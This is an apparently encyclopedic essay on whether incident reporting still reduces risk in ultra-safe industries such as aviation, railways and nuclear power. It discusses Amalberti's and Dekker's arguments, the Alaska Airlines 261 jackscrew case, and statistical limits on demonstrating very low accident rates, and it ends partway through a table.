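# Diminishing returns of incident reporting in ultra-safe systems

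## Accidents, incident reports and what "ultra-safe" means

Incident reporting means recording unwanted events that stopped short of an accident, so that an organisation can find and remove their causes before somebody dies. Airlines, railways, nuclear plants and hospitals all do it, and the law requires it in European civil aviation. Accidents are too rare and too harmful to be the only source of lessons, so organisations also study smaller events, which happen often and cost little to investigate.

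In a few industries, accidents have become so rare that this reasoning is now disputed. René Amalberti, a French physician and safety scientist, argues that reporting loses much of its value once a system is "ultra-safe". Defenders of reporting answer that when accidents are rare, small events are most of what is left to learn from.

### The terms, in one airline

A hypothetical airline operates 300,000 flights a year. Those flights are its exposure, the amount of activity over which one counts accidents. A nuclear operator might measure exposure in reactor-years, and a railway in train-kilometres.

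One foggy morning a maintenance van drives onto a runway while one of the airline's aircraft is coming in to land. The captain sees the van late, applies power and climbs away. This is an incident, an unwanted event short of an accident that somebody reports or could report. It is also a near miss, because it could have become an accident. An inspector later finds that the red lights that should stop vehicles at the runway's edge had been out for a week. The failed lights are a precursor, an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident, and they were one even on the six days when no van drove onto the runway.

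If the aircraft had hit the van and people had died, that would have been an accident, an event in which serious harm occurs. Aviation authorities use a more exact definition. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, in *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), counts an occurrence as an accident if it kills or seriously injures someone, if it does structural damage that would normally need major repair, or if the aircraft is missing. Serious injuries include a broken ankle but not a simple fracture of a toe. A flight on which a passenger breaks an ankle in turbulence is therefore an accident, even if the aircraft was never close to being lost. People who call aviation ultra-safe are counting only catastrophic accidents.

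The Branch also classes an incident as a "serious incident" if there was a high probability of an accident, and lists an attempted landing on an occupied runway as an example. To judge this probability, AAIA, Hong Kong's accident investigation authority, considers the most credible way the incident could have escalated and how effective the remaining defences were; in the fog, the remaining defence was the captain's eyesight.

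Other industries define accidents and incidents differently. Elvik and Voll (2014) explain in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* that an accident on Norwegian railways involves at least some property damage and a few hours of disrupted traffic. Overrunning a stop signal by a few metres is an incident. The reporting system also includes burnt-out light bulbs, cracked train windows and badly kept platforms, so the number of "incidents" depends a good deal on what an industry asks its staff to report.

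### From an event to a remedy

In an incident reporting system, people or machines record incidents, and someone analyses them and acts on the findings. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes most of the steps between recording and action legal duties, so it is a convenient guide to how an incident should be handled.

Somebody has to notice the event. The captain could hardly miss this one, but a driver who sets off towards the runway and stops himself in time leaves no trace unless he reports it. *Detection and Notification*, a handbook chapter by the safety researcher Chris Johnson, describes a hospital study that gives an idea of how many events can be missed. The investigators searched for adverse drug events (harm from medicines) in three ways and found 617. A manual review of patients' charts caught 65% of them, a computer program that looked for signs such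 as orders for antidotes caught 45%, and voluntary reporting by staff caught 4%. The overlap between the methods was small, so the true number was probably higher.

Then the witness has to be willing to report. Fear of punishment keeps people silent, and so does the belief that a report will change nothing. Under the European rules, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and ground staff have 72 hours to report an occurrence that may pose a significant risk. In return, employers and authorities may not use the report to assign blame, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk. People easily lose trust in such protection. *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) says that reports of adverse events fell when a constitutional amendment in Florida opened hospitals' quality records to the public.

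An analyst then has to classify the report so that the incident with the van is grouped with other reports of vehicles on runways. The regulation requires a risk class for every report and a common file format. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, from the airline pilots' federation IFALPA, outlines the standard international record, which has fields for the aircraft model, the phase of flight and the category of event. Without shared labels, similar reports look unrelated. Johnson describes a case of this problem in another chapter, *Motivations for Incident Reporting*. When Boeing gathered maintenance data from airlines, each airline had its own format, and Boeing had to translate them all before it could compare the data.

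Analysis means working out why the van was there, why the lights were dark, and why they stayed dark for a week. Analysts need technical knowledge, time, and the freedom to go back to the witnesses. If an organisation's analysis identifies a safety risk, European law requires it to send preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final ones within three months. Budgets also limit how thorough the analysis can be. Johnson cites an estimate that the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the American scheme for confidential reports, spent about $3 million a year on some 30,000 reports. That is about $100 a report, enough to read it and perhaps make a telephone call.

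Incident reports make people safer only if someone acts on them, and the remedy can easily address the wrong problem. Johnson reproduces a report from a pilot who landed with the wheels up because a new noise-cancelling headset had masked the warning horn. The pilot proposed taking one earpiece off before landing. That would leave the faulty headset in the cockpit, and a British pilot had complained to the UK's confidential reporting scheme that flying with one ear uncovered was itself a significant risk. The European regulation therefore requires an organisation to carry out its remedy and monitor whether it works.

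Telling people what was done about their reports encourages them to keep reporting. The regulation therefore requires employers to inform their staff regularly about the follow-up.

A weak step limits what the others can achieve. Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists, whose incident scheme Johnson quotes, put self-reporting at about 30% of the incidents that an independent observer would record. If analysts then found the real cause in half of the reported cases and half of the remedies worked (both figures are invented), only 7 or 8 events in 100 would lead to a remedy that works. This understates the chance of fixing a recurring hazard, because people have several chances to catch it. Still, an organisation whose analysts are already overloaded gains little from twice as many reports.

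### The scale of risk

Amalberti and his co-authors wanted to know why medicine had not become as safe as flying, so they compared very different activities by their rate of catastrophic events per exposure. A rate of 10⁻² means one catastrophic event in a hundred exposures, and 10⁻⁶ means one in a million.

| Catastrophic risk per exposure | Activities |
|---|---|
| about 10⁻² | extreme mountaineering; the most audacious surgery |
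| about 10⁻⁴ | surgery as a whole |
| about 10⁻⁵ | large chemical companies |
| close to 10⁻⁶ | anaesthesia of healthy patients |
| better than 10⁻⁶ | scheduled civil aviation, nuclear power, European railways |

If anything, the top row understates the risk. Climbers who have reached more than three of the Himalayan peaks above 8,000 metres face a risk of death greater than 1 in 30. Amalberti (2016) presented a later version of the scale in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*. He added activities such as professional fishing and offshore drilling, divided the line into "very unsafe", "unsafe", "safe" and "ultra safe", and wrote "No system beyond this point" at the far end.

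These figures look more precise than they are, because industries count exposure in different units. Civil aviation counts departures, and military aviation counts flight hours. Road statistics often use distance, which, as Amalberti and colleagues point out, can make driving look much safer than flying when the opposite is true. The choice of unit can move an industry several places along the scale, so calling nuclear power ultra-safe means little without specifying the unit. Suppose that reactors of some type had one severe accident in 10,000 years of operation. Their accident rate would be 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the same as surgery's rate in the table, but about one in 88 million per reactor-hour, lower than any rate in the table.

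The scale also counts different events, the death of one patient for surgery and the loss of an aircraft with everyone aboard for aviation. The choice of years also matters when accidents are few. Elvik and Voll put the risk of death for a Norwegian car driver at 35 times that of a train passenger over the ten years to 2011, but at only 5 times over twenty years, because the longer period includes a single disaster in 2000.

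Amalberti and his co-authors concede much of this. They say that they care about the relative ranking, not the exact values, and that they chose industries whose risks differ by many powers of ten so that errors in the figures would not change the ranking. That surely holds for mountaineering and airlines, but the ranking is of little use for comparing industries close together in it, such as anaesthesia and railways.

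The same looseness explains most of the disagreement about where "ultra-safe" begins. Amalberti and his co-authors use 10⁻⁶ in their text, but their summary table gives "better than 10⁻⁵, possibly 10⁻⁶". Writers who draw on Amalberti's earlier paper, from 2001, put the line at 10⁻⁷. Rounding accounts for some of the difference. If an industry loses one aircraft in four million flights, one author can truthfully write "better than 10⁻⁶" and another "close to 10⁻⁷". The choice of unit also contributes. If those flights last two and a half hours on average, the same record is one loss in ten million flight hours, or exactly 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

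The invented airline has 300,000 flights a year, so it would lose an aircraft about every three years at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and about every thirty-three years at 10⁻⁷. Either threshold works for the argument about reporting, because at both rates a company goes years with only lesser events to learn from. An ultra-safe system, then, is one with roughly one catastrophic accident or fewer per million exposures.

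### Three claims that sound like one

The dispute is about the marginal value of a report, which is how much one more report reduces expected harm, given the reports already held. If H(n) is the expected harm after people have dealt with n reports, the marginal value of the next report is H(n) − H(n+1).

Suppose the unlit crossing has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a collision that kills 150 people. The expected harm is 0.0015 deaths a year. If the first report leads the airport to install a gate that removes 90% of the risk, that report prevents an expected 0.00135 deaths a year. A tenth report about the same crossing adds almost nothing, unless it reveals that drivers prop the gate open. But a report about a hazard not yet on file may prevent as many deaths as the first one did, even if it is the 50,000th. The value of a new report depends on how much of the danger the file already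 covers, and the number of reports on file is a poor measure of that.

Reporting can therefore also have a low marginal value and a high total value. An airline might gain very little from its next thousand reports and still lose a great deal by closing the system, because safeguards fail and staff forget what they have learned.

People who talk about "diminishing returns" often mix up three claims. One is that reports become few, which was false on Norwegian railways. Accidents there became very rare, but the number of reported incidents rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011, when there were about 500 incidents for every accident. Elvik and Voll could not determine whether the growth reflected more hazards, more alert staff or just a greater readiness to report.

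Another claim is that reports become unrepresentative. Reports are representative to the degree that the incidents they describe have the same causes as the accidents one wants to prevent, and collecting more reports does not guarantee this. A railway would learn almost nothing about collisions from sixteen thousand reports about light bulbs and platforms. Elvik and Voll give a reason to expect unrepresentative reports in very safe systems, where so many barriers stand between an incident and an accident that some incidents have hardly any chance of becoming one. Less safe systems can have the same problem. For example, voluntary reports that catch 4% of the drug events in a hospital may misrepresent the rest.

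The marginal value of another report can be low even where reports are plentiful and representative. Johnson observes in *Motivations for Incident Reporting* that many submissions only remind the operator of a hazard that everyone understands and nobody can easily avoid.

These claims only partly support one another. Scarcity alone weakens the case against reporting, because if few reports arrive and they bear on the real danger, each should be worth more. To show that scarce reports are nearly worthless, a critic must also show that they concern the wrong things or that nobody can act on them. The remedies differ too. If reports are scarce, the remedy is better detection or stronger protection for witnesses. If they are unrepresentative, collecting more of the same kind is a waste, and one has to look for danger elsewhere. If they pile up unread, the money should go to analysts and repairs.

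Once an industry has made catastrophes rare, does one more incident report still make the next catastrophe less likely, or would the same effort do more good elsewhere? Does the answer also apply to artificial intelligence, where the worst accidents people fear have never happened?

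## The argument that reporting loses value as accidents become rare

Amalberti regards incident reporting as useful at one stage in an industry's life, and he thinks the ultra-safe industries have largely outgrown it. He made the argument in 2001 in *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems*, applied it to medicine in 2005 with three co-authors, and in 2013 included it in a general account of how industries age.

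According to this argument, how safe a system already is determines which safety tools work. When accidents are common, the same kinds recur, so each report can lead someone to a cause worth removing. Once those causes are gone, the remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of small problems, and a report of one small problem alarms nobody. Staff lose interest in reporting. Regulators still keep writing rules, and the accumulated rules make the system rigid and eventually dangerous in new ways.

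Some of these steps rest on observation. The step about combinations of small things, which matters most, is largely conjecture.

### A tool for one stage of life

Amalberti (2013) argues at the start of *Navigating Safety* that an industry needs different safety tools at different ages. He rejects the common assumption that there is one road to safety, that "good students" such as aviation and nuclear power have already travelled it, and that any industry that copies their tools will become as safe.

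He bases these ages on a life cycle adapted chiefly from Thomas Hughes's work on the growth of electric power. At first, a few inventors work on prototypes, and most of the people killed in accidents are the inventors themselves. Over the next several decades, companies sell the invention and engineers remove its defects. Safety improves quickly, even though no department is in charge of it, because technical improvements also make the product safer. By the time an accident comes to court, the company can usually show that the same accident could no longer happen.

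In the last period, progress slows. Companies set up safety departments and intensify the familiar remedies. Accidents are now rare, but the public finds each one less tolerable. Eventually a rival technology is ready, and one notorious accident leads people to abandon the old one. This happened to airships after the Hindenburg disaster, although by Amalberti's account scheduled aeroplanes remained more dangerous than the last Zeppelins for about twenty years.

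Amalberti's diagram of the cycle labels the value of experience feedback, which French engineers call REX (*retour d'expérience*). Feedback is introduced with the quality procedures of the middle period, when it helps engineers find the original defects. In the last period companies use those procedures more intensively than ever, and he thinks much of the extra effort only moves the danger elsewhere.

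He illustrates the cycle with cases, including airships, blood transfusion and photographic film, but does not fit it to accident figures. It does yield a testable prediction: a satellite-guided system should replace airliners with pilots in the cockpit around 2030 or 2040.

The more modest claim that the same tools achieve different results in different industries has better support. Amalberti and colleagues observe that the chemical industry and road safety adopted the tools of the safest industries, became much safer over two decades, and then levelled off well short of aviation. But they attribute this plateau mostly to a trade-off between safety, performance and the way each profession organises its work, so their observation does not show that a tool stops being effective at a certain level of safety.

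Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, also say that the value of some practices depends on the level of safety already reached, but they mention this only briefly at the end of a literature review and do not test it. But one study in their review ranked safety measures in construction by how much they achieved, and put incident investigation and record-keeping near the bottom. Construction is far from ultra-safe, so if the ranking is right, investigating incidents can achieve little for reasons unrelated to the rarity of accidents.

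### What early reports achieve

The tail of the Douglas DC-9 airliner shows how useful reports can be when a machine is new. The tailplane moves up and down with a nut that travels along a threaded rod, the jackscrew. Sidney Dekker recounts in *Why we need new accident models* that after only a year of flying, Douglas learned that the thread was wearing much faster than its engineers had predicted. The company then advised airlines to measure the wear every 3,600 flight hours.

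Fixing reported hazards leaves fewer to report, and those that remain are mostly rare because reporting removes the frequent ones first. Suppose an airline has three hazards, which appear on average once a month, once in ten years and once in a thousand years, and engineers remove each one as soon as somebody reports it. After five years, the monthly hazard has almost certainly gone. The chance that the ten-year hazard has appeared is about 39%, and for the thousand-year hazard it is about 0.5%.

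Everyone in the dispute can accept this, but it doesn't establish how easy the remaining hazards are to recognise. A rare hazard may be obvious when it appears, like a van on a runway. Amalberti's conclusion that late reports are worth little follows only if the remaining hazards are hard to recognise as well as rare.

### Accidents made of small things

In a passage of his 2001 paper that Dekker quotes, Amalberti writes that accidents in the safest systems usually occur "in the absence of any serious breakdown or even of any serious error". He attributes these accidents to combinations of factors, none of which could cause an accident, or even a serious incident, by itself. He concludes that reporting becomes less relevant for predicting major disasters.

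Suppose an accident requires a tired crew, a confusing chart, a strong crosswind and a misheard instruction, and each is present on one flight in fifty, independently of the others. All four coincide on one flight in 6.25 million, or about once in 21 years for an airline with 300,000 flights a year. The confusing chart is on board 6,000 of those flights each year and almost always does no harm, so an analyst who classifies a report about it as minor has a lot of experience to support that judgment. If the analyst tracks 200 such conditions, there are nearly 65 million possible combinations of four. Almost all are harmless, and the analyst can't tell in advance which one is deadly.

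By the same numbers, at least three of the four conditions would coincide on nine or ten flights a year. Defenders of near-miss programmes could reply that these are the kind of flights they want to find.

Dekker's real case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the sea off California in 2000 after the thread in its jackscrew nut had worn away. The aircraft was an MD-80, a successor to the DC-9 with the same kind of jackscrew. Douglas had originally recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. The regulator also agreed to longer intervals between wear measurements, which reached about 9,550 hours, and by Dekker's account nobody broke a rule.

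Mechanics often greased the part at night, standing in the basket of a lift truck and reaching through two panels barely big enough for a hand. One mechanic had started wearing a head lamp. He had no reason to report any of this, because the job was always like that. Before 1985, failing to measure the wear every 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident, but by 1996 the official schedule allowed almost four times as long.

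Dekker concludes that in very safe systems, accidents arise from normal work and incidents do not precede them. On this view, the common-cause hypothesis, that minor incidents and major accidents have the same causes, is false in such systems, and incident reporting is of doubtful value for making them safer.

Flight 261 supports Amalberti's point about reporting better than it supports his description of the accidents. A single part failed completely, which looks like a serious breakdown. Investigators also found no evidence that anybody had greased the part adequately at the last scheduled interval, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease, which looks like a serious error.

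Nobody could see the breakdown coming because technicians did not have to record the wear they measured, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in the figures. When the wear was last measured, in 1997, the first reading was exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. A second reading was more favourable, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. Incident reports missed this slow drift, which a simple log of measurements might have caught by showing how fast the thread was wearing.

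One accident cannot show what accidents in ultra-safe systems are usually like. With hindsight, investigators can find a string of small, ordinary conditions behind almost any crash, including crashes in unsafe industries. To show that accidents differ in kind once a system has become very safe, researchers would have to compare the proportion involving a serious failure before and after that point. Until someone does, the claim that the remaining accidents involve no serious failure is a plausible conjecture.

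Amalberti also distrusts reports because of his research on individual operators. People at work make several errors an hour and catch most of them. He argues that the rate of errors does not predict accidents, and that a decline in people's ability to detect and correct errors is a better predictor. If he is right, a system that mainly collects errors is counting the wrong thing, whether accidents are rare or common.

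### Why people stop reporting

Amalberti and colleagues describe five barriers on the way to ultra-safety. To cross the early ones, a profession has to give up unlimited performance, personal autonomy, and the craftsman's wish to be more than an interchangeable expert. Next it has to stop its members from protecting themselves against lawsuits in ways that hurt their colleagues. The fifth barrier is a by-product of success. Protective layers accumulate, the reporting of accidents "loses relevance", and people forget to do it. Risks then become harder to see, and officials make decisions without clear proof that those decisions help.

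The paper gives no figures for this loss of interest. It mentions only one fall in reporting, in Florida's hospitals, and fear of publicity explains that fall better than indifference does. On Norway's railways, staff filed more and more reports even though accidents had become very rare.

Fear and money are better-supported explanations. Amalberti himself describes what happened on French charter flights after a series of crashes in August 2005. Crews began following procedures strictly and telling the authorities and passengers about technical faults, so passengers refused to board. Two years later, some of the airlines had gone back to disclosing as little as possible.

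Dekker and Pitzer describe how firms tie bonuses, contracts and promotions to low injury counts, which gives everyone a reason to keep the counts low on paper. In an extreme case, people flew the bodies of dead workers to another country. Such figures can be badly misleading. The 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people after six years of supposedly incident-free work.

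If fear and bonuses keep people quiet, a fall in reporting doesn't show that the missing reports were worthless, and they may have been the most useful ones. Dekker and Pitzer also describe the opposite problem, in which organisations hold vast numbers of incident reports, often still open, and analyse too few of them. The rarity of accidents doesn't cause this problem either.

### Rules that nobody withdraws

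Until 1999, Amalberti was head of safety and human factors at the Joint Aviation Authorities, which wrote common rules for European aviation. Amalberti and colleagues report that the organization was producing more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year, although the safety of world commercial aviation had stayed at 10⁻⁶ for years. Little was known about which texts kept aircraft safe, so the regulators never discarded any.

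The count is the strongest evidence in the argument, but it does not show that incident reports caused the growth. It does not separate texts that answered a report from those that dealt with new equipment or simply clarified older rules. Amalberti's own examples of rules and spending that react to events mostly begin with notorious accidents. After 39 people died in the Mont Blanc tunnel in 1999, France spent about €50 million on a few large Alpine tunnels where few people had died in twenty years, apart from that disaster. By his account, this was far more than the state invested in all of road safety over the same period, when more than 8,000 people a year were dying on French roads. Publicity distorted this spending, and routine incident reports, such as one about a confusing chart, get no publicity.

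A plateau in the accident rate is also hard to interpret. The new texts may have had no effect, or they may have held the rate steady while the industry changed.

Still, there are good reasons to think safety measures can do harm. Rules begin to contradict one another, and pilots break more of them. Software that stops pilots from flying too fast or too slow has become an important cause of several near misses and accidents, because crews misunderstood its logic. Restrictions on blood donors cut the transmission of HIV and hepatitis tenfold, but also reduced the blood supply. In France, where doctors became more reluctant to transfuse after the HIV scandal, severe anaemia returned.

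Amalberti generalises from such cases by distinguishing "controlled safety", which comes from rules and standard procedures, from "managed safety", which comes from people's skill in handling surprises. He thinks that more of one usually means less of the other, since people who always follow procedures get less practice at improvising. An industry that has pushed controlled safety very far may then suffer a new kind of accident that its staff would once have known how to prevent.

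This is the most radical form of the argument. If each report leads to a rule, and each rule does slightly more harm than the hazard it removes, each additional report makes the system more dangerous. But the harm comes from the rules, and organisations can respond to a report without adding one. They can do nothing, or they can delete a rule if they learn from the report that it conflicts with another. Rules also accumulate outside ultra-safe industries. Most hospital work is far from ultra-safe, yet French authorities revised the fire regulations for hospitals five times in eight years, with few data on whether this helped.

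### Is there a limit?

Drawing on the 2001 paper, Dekker restates the argument as a claim about a frontier at a risk of 10⁻⁷ per operation. He says that every system that reaches it stops improving. More incident reporting, quality management, staff checks and rules seem to do little to reduce the risk further, though he adds that they may still be necessary to keep it at 10⁻⁷.

An airline manager who overlooks that last concession could misread Dekker's frontier as a reason to shut down the reporting system.

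Progress was observed to slow, and accident records can show whether the slowdown lasted, but the idea that 10⁻⁷ is a frontier is a guess. Even the figure depends partly on the unit of exposure. Dekker and Pitzer find plateaus in many industries, mainly in counts of minor injuries, and blame management habits: the demand for strict compliance, the belief that paperwork controls risk, and the pressure to produce good numbers. If industries level off at very different degrees of safety, and for reasons that managers could change, it is hard to see why 10⁻⁷ would be special.

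### What Amalberti recommends instead

Amalberti and colleagues advise simplifying systems whose risks have become hard to see. They say regulators should eliminate unproductive rules and give professionals more room for judgement. Amalberti goes further in *Navigating Safety*, arguing that a mature industry should not push for more safety than society demands. He says it should adjust its safety tools to its age, as a doctor treats influenza more cautiously in a frail old patient than in a man of twenty, and invest in the technology that will replace it. He also wants regulators to move away from counting accidents and near-accidents and towards explaining openly why safety spending must have a limit.

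Part of this is a view about how much risk a society should accept, which evidence about reporting cannot prove right or wrong. The advice to prune rules is more practical, but accidents are so rare that a regulator who deletes a rule cannot tell from the accident figures whether the deletion was safe, just as nobody could tell whether adding the rule had helped. The regulator would need other evidence of how people now do the work and what goes wrong. Incident reports are one source of that evidence, so Amalberti's advice to prune rules gives a reason to keep collecting them.

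Little of this applies to industries where accidents are still common, and Amalberti does not advise them to report less. He and his colleagues praise the "robust" near-miss reporting system that American nuclear plants built after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and they recommend that medicine learn from aviation's decades of monitoring and feedback. They criticize health care for wanting to copy what aviation does now. Health care has yet to cross even the first barrier, accepting limits on its own performance, and reporting alone will not be enough to do that.

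The right advice can differ within one hospital. Amalberti and colleagues place blood transfusion and the anaesthesia of healthy patients among the activities that can become ultra-safe, and intensive care and surgical wards among those that will always carry more risk. By their reasoning, a hospital's transfusion service might benefit from removing some of its rules, while its surgical ward still has frequent, repeated failures that staff can report and fix.

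## What statistics can show when accidents are very rare

A regulator can use simple arithmetic to work out how many years without an accident it would need before concluding from the accident record that a rule was safe to delete. The calculation does not depend on whether Amalberti is right about how industries age or why people stop reporting.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every flight has the same small chance p of a catastrophic accident, and that the outcome of one flight has no bearing on the next. The chance that n flights in a row end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the accident rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set

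(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n exposures without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n.

To support a rate of 10⁻⁷, an airline therefore needs about 30 million flights without a catastrophe. The invented airline, with 300,000 flights a year, would take a century to fly that many. If it had one accident, it would need about 47 million flights in total.

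The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. This is easily mistaken for a 95% probability that the airline is safe enough. Safe airlines can also fail the test. One whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ has only a 5% chance of completing the 30 million flights without an accident. An airline has an even chance of passing only if its true rate is less than a quarter of the bound it wants to prove.

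Comparing two rates is no easier. Suppose deleting the rule doubles the airline's risk from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. The chance of a decade without an accident falls from 74% to 55%, so a decade without one is weak evidence about whether the rule mattered. For the same reason, one airline's accidents cannot show whether a reporting system works.

A hundred such airlines could pool their flights and reach the 30 million in a year. But the bound would then apply to their average accident rate, and one dangerous airline could go undetected among ninety-nine safe ones.

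### Why testing does not close the gap

Engineers who assess critical software face the same arithmetic with stricter targets. The civil aircraft target quoted most prominently in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini objected that it had to cover failures of every kind if it came from an analysis of the aircraft's total risk.

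In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

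A Bayesian, who treats the unknown rate as something to hold beliefs about, does no better without other information. Call the failure rate λ, and suppose the observer begins by regarding every value of λ as equally plausible. The chance of t₀ hours without failure is e^(−λt₀), so after a clean run the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that belief gives

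t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A record of some number of hours without an accident supports an even chance of the same number again. After a thousand accident-free hours, the chance of another thousand is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. An even chance of a billion accident-free hours requires a billion accident-free hours of observation first.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting belief is unrealistic. It is meant to represent ignorance, but it is pessimistic because it puts most of its weight on very high failure rates. They therefore also asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to give the software a 50% chance of running another million hours after 1,000 hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer must start by giving it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test adds almost nothing to the observer's confidence.

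Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns. In the test record of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers remove the most frequent faults first, as with the airline's three hazards, and those that remain can be extremely rare. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging record of a small experimental program and found that it would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last of those faults would take 340,000 years.

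Repairs can also introduce faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that the reliability of some large software programs levels off, because eventually a fix is as likely to do harm as good. Safety can therefore plateau even without the bureaucratic habits that Amalberti describes.

### Too many combinations

All of this concerns estimating a rate. An engineer can still learn a great deal from one event if its mechanism is clear, and doesn't need data from 30 million landings to decide that runway edge lights should work. Reports are harder to use if Amalberti is right that the remaining accidents come from combinations of factors that look harmless.

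Suppose an analyst recognises 50 contributing factors, and an accident requires a particular three of them at once. There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible triples, so 10,000 reports that each describe one triple would average about half a report per triple. If all triples were equally common, about 11,800 would never appear in the reports, while about 300 would appear three or more times by chance. A triple that occurred five times as often as the average would appear two or three times on average and attract no attention.

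Collecting more reports helps slowly. It would take 588,000 reports to average 30 for each combination of three factors. If accidents need four factors, there are 230,300 combinations to cover.

But the same 10,000 reports contain, on average, 600 mentions of each factor and about 24 of each pair. If two of the three deadly factors cause trouble without the third, the analyst has a fair chance of noticing. The danger stays hidden only if the factors are harmless alone and in pairs.

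People can also prevent a combination without identifying it. Each factor belongs to 1,176 of the triples, so removing one factor eliminates 6% of them, including any deadly ones that nobody knew about. *Chasing the Black Swan* (Jones, 2023), an essay from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, retells the plot of an old film in which a bird knocks out one engine of an airliner. The jolt spills the captain's coffee into an unsealed equipment box, where it shorts the circuits and stops the other engine. The airport is congested, so the captain heads for a beach, where the aircraft hits a pier that a contractor should have removed the week before. No analyst would have found that sequence in a file of incidents, but a mechanic would have prevented it by sealing the box, knowing only that liquids damage electronics.

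### More danger or more candour

A rise or fall in the number of reports does not by itself show whether safety has changed, because that number is the product of how many events happen, what share of them people notice, and what share of those they report. If 1,000 events occur and staff report 20% of them, there are 200 reports. If events then fall by half and staff come to trust the system enough to report 50%, the number of reports rises to 250 even though safety has improved greatly. This is why Elvik and Voll could not interpret the sixfold rise in reports on Norwegian railways.

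Sveen, Sarriegi and Gonzalez (2007), in *Incident Learning Systems*, simulated an organisation in which staff detect, report and learn from mishaps. When managers reduced blame by 75%, the true number of harmful events fell, but the number reported rose for a year and then settled slightly above its old level. In another run, managers supplied only 95% of the investigators needed. A backlog formed, investigators hurried, and staff reported less because reporting seemed to achieve less. Harmful events became considerably more common, but the number reported rose only a little, so managers would have seen hardly any change.

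The simulation is based on the safety literature and assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes. It can show that incident counts may mislead, but not how often they do in real organisations. Sveen and colleagues advise managers to follow other indicators, such as the severity of events. Severity helps if people are less likely to conceal severe events than trivial ones, but changes in reporting can distort it too.

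Ratios have the same weakness. Johnson's *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reports that American railways had 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries among direct employees on duty from 1997 to 2000, and 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries among contractors. That is one death for every 284 injuries among employees and one for every 47 among contractors. Contractors may have done more dangerous work, or they may have reported fewer of their injuries. The figures also omit how many people were in each group and how long they worked, so they do not show which group was safer.

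### Starting with more than ignorance

The pessimistic results about testing assume that the operating record is the only evidence. Engineers usually have more, because they can make a beam stronger than it needs to be, change a proven design only slightly, or test a prototype until its flaws emerge. Littlewood and Strigini accept these as good reasons for confidence in a bridge or a pump, but think they are weaker for software, which can fail on one peculiar input without being under unusual stress. A development method's good track record also adds only modest confidence. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who knew nothing beforehand about its success rate should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Ten successes out of ten support about 92%, far from the certainty that an ultra-safe system requires.

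Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. They said that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and that they had never proposed a fixed number, though they were often read that way. Cheap computers had meanwhile made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubts were now about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

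They also wanted more attention to the probability that a system has no relevant faults. Suppose an assessor gives software a 50% chance of being flawless and knows nothing about its failure rate if it is flawed. Let u be the chance that a flawed version would survive t hours. After t hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t is (1 + u²)/(1 + u). This is lowest when u is about 0.41, where it is still 83%, compared with 50% for the ignorant observer.

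Conservative Bayesian inference is based on finding the least favourable case. Zhao and colleagues observe that a full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and that assessors usually fill the gaps in their knowledge with a mathematically convenient curve. When failures are rare or absent, the choice of curve can determine the answer. In the conservative version, assessors state only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹". The calculation then gives the worst result that any set of beliefs consistent with that statement could produce.

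For an airline that wants to show a rate below 10⁻⁷, the worst case is easy to describe. If the airline is good, its rate is exactly 10⁻⁹, and if it is bad, its rate is only just above 10⁻⁷, so that a clean record does as little as possible to tell the two apart. With prior confidence θ, the airline reaches 95% confidence after n clean flights, where

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁹).

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ | Clean flights needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁷ |
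|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million |
| 50% | 30 million |
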